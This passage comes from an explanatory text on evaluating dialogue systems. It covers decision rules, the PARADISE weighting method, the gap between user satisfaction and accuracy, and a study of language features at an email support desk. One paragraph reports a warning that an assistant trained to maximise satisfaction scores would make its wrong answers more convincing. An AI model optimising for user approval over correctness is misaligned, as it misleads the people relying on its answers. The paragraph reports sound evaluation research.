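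### Three decision rules

The hospital could name one primary outcome in advance, such as the time a doctor takes to finish a letter, and adopt the discharge-letter tool only if that outcome improves. It would still report the other measures, but they would not affect the decision. This stops anyone from picking whichever measure happened to look good. If the hospital tested five unrelated measures at the 5% level, a tool that made no difference would have about a 12% chance of looking significantly better on at least one. However, a tool could pass by saving three minutes a letter even if it added wrong doses.

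Alternatively, the hospital could set a threshold for every measure. It might require at most one harmful error per 1,000 letters, at least one minute saved per letter, and no increase in reported workload. Then a large gain on one measure could not make up for harm on another. However, as with guard measures, each added threshold makes it more likely that a good tool will fail by chance.

The hospital could also combine the measures into a weighted score, which lets good results on one measure offset bad results on another. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents in conversation, combines five aspects of dialogue quality this way. Correctness has a weight of 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency have 0.20 each, and adaptability has 0.10. An agent with zero for correctness and full marks for everything else would score 0.70, higher than the 0.65 for an agent with full marks for correctness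 and half marks for everything else. *ToolTurns* reduces this danger by reporting task success separately.

A sensible evaluation of the discharge-letter tool would set a threshold for harmful errors, because no time saving makes up for a wrong dose, and make time the primary outcome. A weighted score would be more useful for choosing between two safe tools, one slightly faster and the other slightly more pleasant to use.

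### How PARADISE finds the weights

Anyone who uses a weighted score has to justify the weights. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed calculating them from users' satisfaction. It was responding to a study in which researchers compared two telephone agents that gave train times. Agent A checked each detail with the caller ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while Agent B mentioned the details as it asked its next question. Agent A completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to decide whether task completion or length mattered more.

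PARADISE calculates performance as task success minus the costs of the conversation:

performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance described earlier. PARADISE uses it to compare the details that the caller and the system exchanged, such as the departure city, with the correct details for the caller's task. Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of turns or of utterances used to correct misunderstandings, and α and the *w*s are weights.

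These measures have different units, so N converts each one to a standardised score:

N(x) = (x − average) ÷ standard deviation

A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of all the conversations in the study. The evaluator then asks users how satisfied they were and runs a regression to find the weights that make the formula best predict their answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight per agent. They started with kappa and two costs, the total number of utterances and the number of repair utterances. They dropped the total because it had a correlation of 0.91 with repairs and so added little information. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 for kappa and 0.78 for repairs.

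| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Standardised kappa | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Standardised repairs | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average satisfaction (1–6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Agent A: 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44

Agent B: 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) ≈ 0.44

Agent B has the higher score, but with so few callers the difference is not significant at the 5% level (p < .07). Agent A would score higher only if task success had almost three times the weight of repairs.

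The choice of agent depends on the decision rule. Six of Agent A's eight callers got all the right details, but only four of Agent B's did. If the railway had required 70% of callers to get everything right, it would have rejected Agent B, which ranks higher under PARADISE.

### Satisfaction as the standard

PARADISE treats user satisfaction as the standard for judging everything else. Accuracy counts only to the extent that it increases satisfaction, so a system that gives wrong answers can still score well if users are satisfied with it.

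In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues reported the method's first real applications, to a system that let people check their email by telephone and another that gave train times. In both cases, callers' belief that they had completed the task predicted their satisfaction better than kappa did. This gives some reason for concern, because the equations predicted one self-report partly from another. If the callers in the restaurant study had supplied the data, their mistaken belief that they had succeeded might have counted in the system's favour.

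*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between satisfaction and accuracy. Programmers asked an AI assistant whether medical-records software met legal privacy requirements. They agreed with its answers 91–94% of the time, but its verdicts matched those of two experts poorly, with an F1 score of 0.38. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missed answers. The researchers applied PARADISE and found that shorter replies, fewer turns spent supplying information and more initiative from the assistant predicted satisfaction. Task success did not remain in the equation. With only 32 conversations and 21 candidate predictors, the analysis could have missed an effect of accuracy.

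Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an assistant to maximise the score from this equation, because the assistant's wrong answers would become more convincing. Walker and colleagues had suggested using PARADISE scores for that kind of training.

The satisfaction score itself is also open to doubt. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) cites Hone and Graham's objection that adding up the questionnaire's answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The eight questions cover matters as different as the clarity of the voice, the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the system regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding up only the answers relevant to the part of the system being evaluated.

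The weights may not carry over to a new version either. Hajdinjak and Mihelič tested two versions of a spoken weather service with 76 and 68 users. Satisfaction fell mainly when the first version replied that it had no data, but such replies made no significant difference in the second. The two equations had no predictors in common. The first equation explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction and the second only 26%, even after the researchers removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers. Some change was to be expected, since a person managed the conversations in the first version and a program did so in the second, but developers often change their systems.

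Satisfaction can also depend on things that measures of success and cost leave out. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues studied conversations between library users and librarians and found that these measures alone predicted satisfaction poorly. How often people talked over each other when not discussing the task helped to predict it, presumably because this reflected their rapport.

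Walker and colleagues' best reply is that weights need an outside standard, or evaluators will choose the ones they like. They did not claim that their weights were universal, and they advised caution about applying an equation to other systems or tasks. They also mentioned that data on willingness to pay for or use a system could test the form of their equation. An evaluator could replace satisfaction with an outcome such as repeat purchases without changing the arithmetic.

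This is a good defence for a service whose main purpose is to please its users, but a weak one for the discharge-letter tool, because doctors' satisfaction is a poor guide to how much a patient's safety should count. Nakano, Takeuchi and Komatani (2026), in *A Methodology for Identifying Evaluation Items for Practical Dialogue Systems*, also argue that practical systems need measures beyond user satisfaction, and propose deriving them from a model of how the system serves the business. Another option is to make satisfaction one part of the score, as *A method to standardize usability metrics into a single score* does by combining it with effectiveness and efficiency.

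The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* reports that evaluators now use PARADISE much less because it cannot handle the complexity of newer chatbots. However, any weighted score raises the question of what should determine the weights.

### An email support desk

*Solving the Task but Not the Problem* reports a study in which the choice of rule changes the verdict (Braun, 2026, *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*). The study took place at a company that arranges energy contracts for consumers. Its support desk received up to 1,200 emails a day and was struggling to keep up. The company wanted staff to spend less time on each email and customers to wait less, especially those with urgent requests.

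The company introduced a new email program with four language features. One sorted emails by topic, such as cancellations or questions about bonus payments, and another marked their priority as low, normal or high. A third picked out details such as customer numbers and displayed the matching records. The last used the topic to suggest a reply template.

Braun reports an accuracy of 0.90 for topics and 0.85 for priorities on emails that staff had labelled by hand. To find out whether the features helped in practice, the company gave staff eight weeks to get used to the new program, then logged their work for ten days without the features, ten days with them and ten more without them. Braun added the last period because the number of emails had jumped when the features were on.

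| | Before | With features | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails opened per day | 486 | 546 | 677 |
| Average handling time | 3 min 19 s | 2 min 39 s | 2 min 25 s |
| First contact, urgent emails | 293 min | 260 min | – |
| First contact, low-priority emails | 300 min | 491 min | – |

Afterwards, 19 employees received a questionnaire. Of those who answered, 59% preferred the new program with the features, 11% preferred it without them and 30% wanted the old program back. The version with the features scored 70 on the System Usability Scale, slightly above average, but Braun thinks the score mostly reflects the new program's design.

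On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), staff were on average almost exactly neutral (−0.05) about whether they were more productive without the features. They agreed slightly (0.32) that they enjoyed the version with the features more. They did not claim that the features made them faster, so their preference does not contradict the timings.

### A 20% saving that did not hold up

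If Braun had stopped after the second period, the results would have been 199 seconds without the features and 159 seconds with them, and the company could have announced a saving of 20%.

When the company removed the features, handling time fell by another 9%. It should have risen if the features had caused that saving. The most likely explanation is the growing number of emails, since Braun found that staff worked faster when they had more to do. They opened 39% more emails a day in the last period than in the first. Multiplying the emails opened by the average handling time gives about 27 hours of work a day in both periods, so staff may have fitted the extra emails into the time they had. They may also still have been getting quicker with the new program.

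The last period removes the support for the 20% figure, but it doesn't prove that the features saved no time. If handling time had fallen steadily over the three periods for other reasons, it would have been about 172 seconds in the middle period, 13 seconds more than Braun measured. If it had fallen in a straight line as the number of emails rose, it would have been about 182 seconds, or 23 seconds more. The features might account for some of that difference, but so might chance. Braun gives no confidence intervals, and some employees' speed varied a great deal between periods. The paper's conclusion that there is no clear evidence of an effect is therefore fair.

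The first-contact times are harder to interpret because Braun gives none for the last period. With the features, urgent customers heard back 33 minutes sooner and low-priority customers 191 minutes later. Sorting a queue doesn't give the staff more time, so answering some customers sooner makes others wait longer. But the staff also had 12% more emails to open, which could have lengthened the waits even without sorting.

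### Why accurate sorting did not help

The accuracy of 0.90 overstates how well the topic feature worked. Braun's results table also shows that the program chose the right topic for only 75% of the 259 test emails. The higher figure appears to be an average over six yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is a cancellation. A program gets most of these right by answering "no" to rare topics. By this measure, a program that labelled every email "other" would score about 0.86.

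"Other" was also by far the most common topic, with 148 of the 259 test emails. Knowing that an email belongs to none of the usual topics hardly helps anyone answer it. From the published figures, the program gave a correct and specific topic to 62 emails (24%) and a wrong specific topic to 20. Suppose each correct topic saved 30 seconds and each wrong one cost 15:

average saving = (62 × 30 − 20 × 15) ÷ 259 ≈ 6 seconds per email

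That is 3% of the original handling time, which a ten-day comparison with a changing workload would be very unlikely to detect. Braun argues that handling time should still have improved if the features had been useful for the emails with a known topic, but by this calculation the improvement could have been too small to see.

The suggested templates had limited scope too, because staff wrote 54% of their replies without any template. The new program also put the templates in the email window, whereas staff had previously copied them from a separate customer database. This simple change may have saved more time than the language features, but Braun has no timings from the old program for comparison.

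The company could have learned much of this before building anything, by counting how many emails fell into each topic and timing how long staff took to identify the topic and find a template. If these steps took only a few seconds, even perfect features could not have saved much time.

### One study, several verdicts

Braun calls handling time the most important KPI but does not describe a decision rule. The thresholds in this table are invented to show what the company might have decided.

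| Rule | Result | Verdict on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome: handling time, compared with both periods without the features | No clear saving | Not worth keeping for speed |
| Primary outcome: first contact for urgent emails | 11% faster | Keep |
| Thresholds: reported topic accuracy of at least 0.85, handling time at least 10% lower, no group of customers waiting over 25% longer, and most staff in favour | Passes on accuracy and staff preference, fails on customer waiting times, no clear result for handling time | Reject |
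| Weighted score based on staff preference | 59% in favour | Keep |
| Weighted score based on customers' waiting time | 33 minutes gained for urgent emails, 191 lost for low-priority ones | Depends on the weights |

Staff preference is only a rough substitute for PARADISE, which would need each employee's satisfaction alongside that employee's results.

From the waiting times, the company can work out how much more an urgent customer's time must matter for the sorting to be worthwhile. If there are as many urgent emails as low-priority ones, a minute of an urgent customer's waiting must count for more than 191 ÷ 33, or about 5.8, low-priority minutes. This ignores normal-priority emails and assumes that the sorting caused both changes. Still, managers will find it easier to discuss whether an urgent minute is worth six low-priority ones, as it probably is for a customer about to lose their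 electricity, than to defend a weight of 0.3.

A manager who chose the rule after seeing these results could reach almost any verdict. The company could also keep only some of the four features, such as the topic labels but not the priorities. The study would not show the effect of that change, because it switched all four features on and off together.

### Limits of the study

Braun took measurements at one company for 30 days, with no control group. The study did not measure customer satisfaction or the quality of the replies, so a feature that helped staff write better replies in the same time would have looked useless.

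Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The three preference percentages cannot all come from 19 answers. Staff opened about 5,460 emails during the ten days with the features, but Braun counts about 10,900 topic labels that staff confirmed or corrected. They confirmed 86% of these labels, although only 75% were right in the test, perhaps because they accepted wrong labels that made no difference to their work.

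The technology was also simple and much older than today's language models. The topic and priority features used word frequencies and a basic statistical classifier, and fixed rules picked out the customer details. The features sorted emails, found information or selected existing replies, but none of them wrote new text, so the study is only indirect evidence about NLG. A language model could draft replies to the "other" emails, for which the templates were little use, but staff would have to check the drafts, and only another trial could show whether using them saved time.

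### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to check an evaluator's verdict or to reach a different one:

- The claim that the evaluation tests, what the system is for, and who would benefit from it.
- The version of the system, the dates of the study and the baseline.
- Who took part, how the evaluator recruited them, and which people or cases are missing from the results.
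- The exact definition of every measure, including the wording of questions and the formula for any score. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, point out that two studies reporting "fluency" may not have evaluated the same thing, and Braun's two figures for topic accuracy show that the same is true of "accuracy".
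- The decision rule, with its primary outcome, thresholds or weights, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.
- The results for every measure, including the unfavourable ones, in ordinary units such as minutes or errors, with the number of observations and a confidence interval.
- The share of cases in which the system could have made a difference, such as the share of emails with a recognisable topic.
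- Anything else that changed during the study, such as the workload, the staff or other software.
- Results for each group that might lose out, such as low-priority customers, and the number of harmful errors, with a description of how the evaluator looked for them.
- Who paid for the study, and whether the evaluator has a stake in the system.
- The verdict, the setting it applies to, and how far the results or weights would have to change to reverse it.
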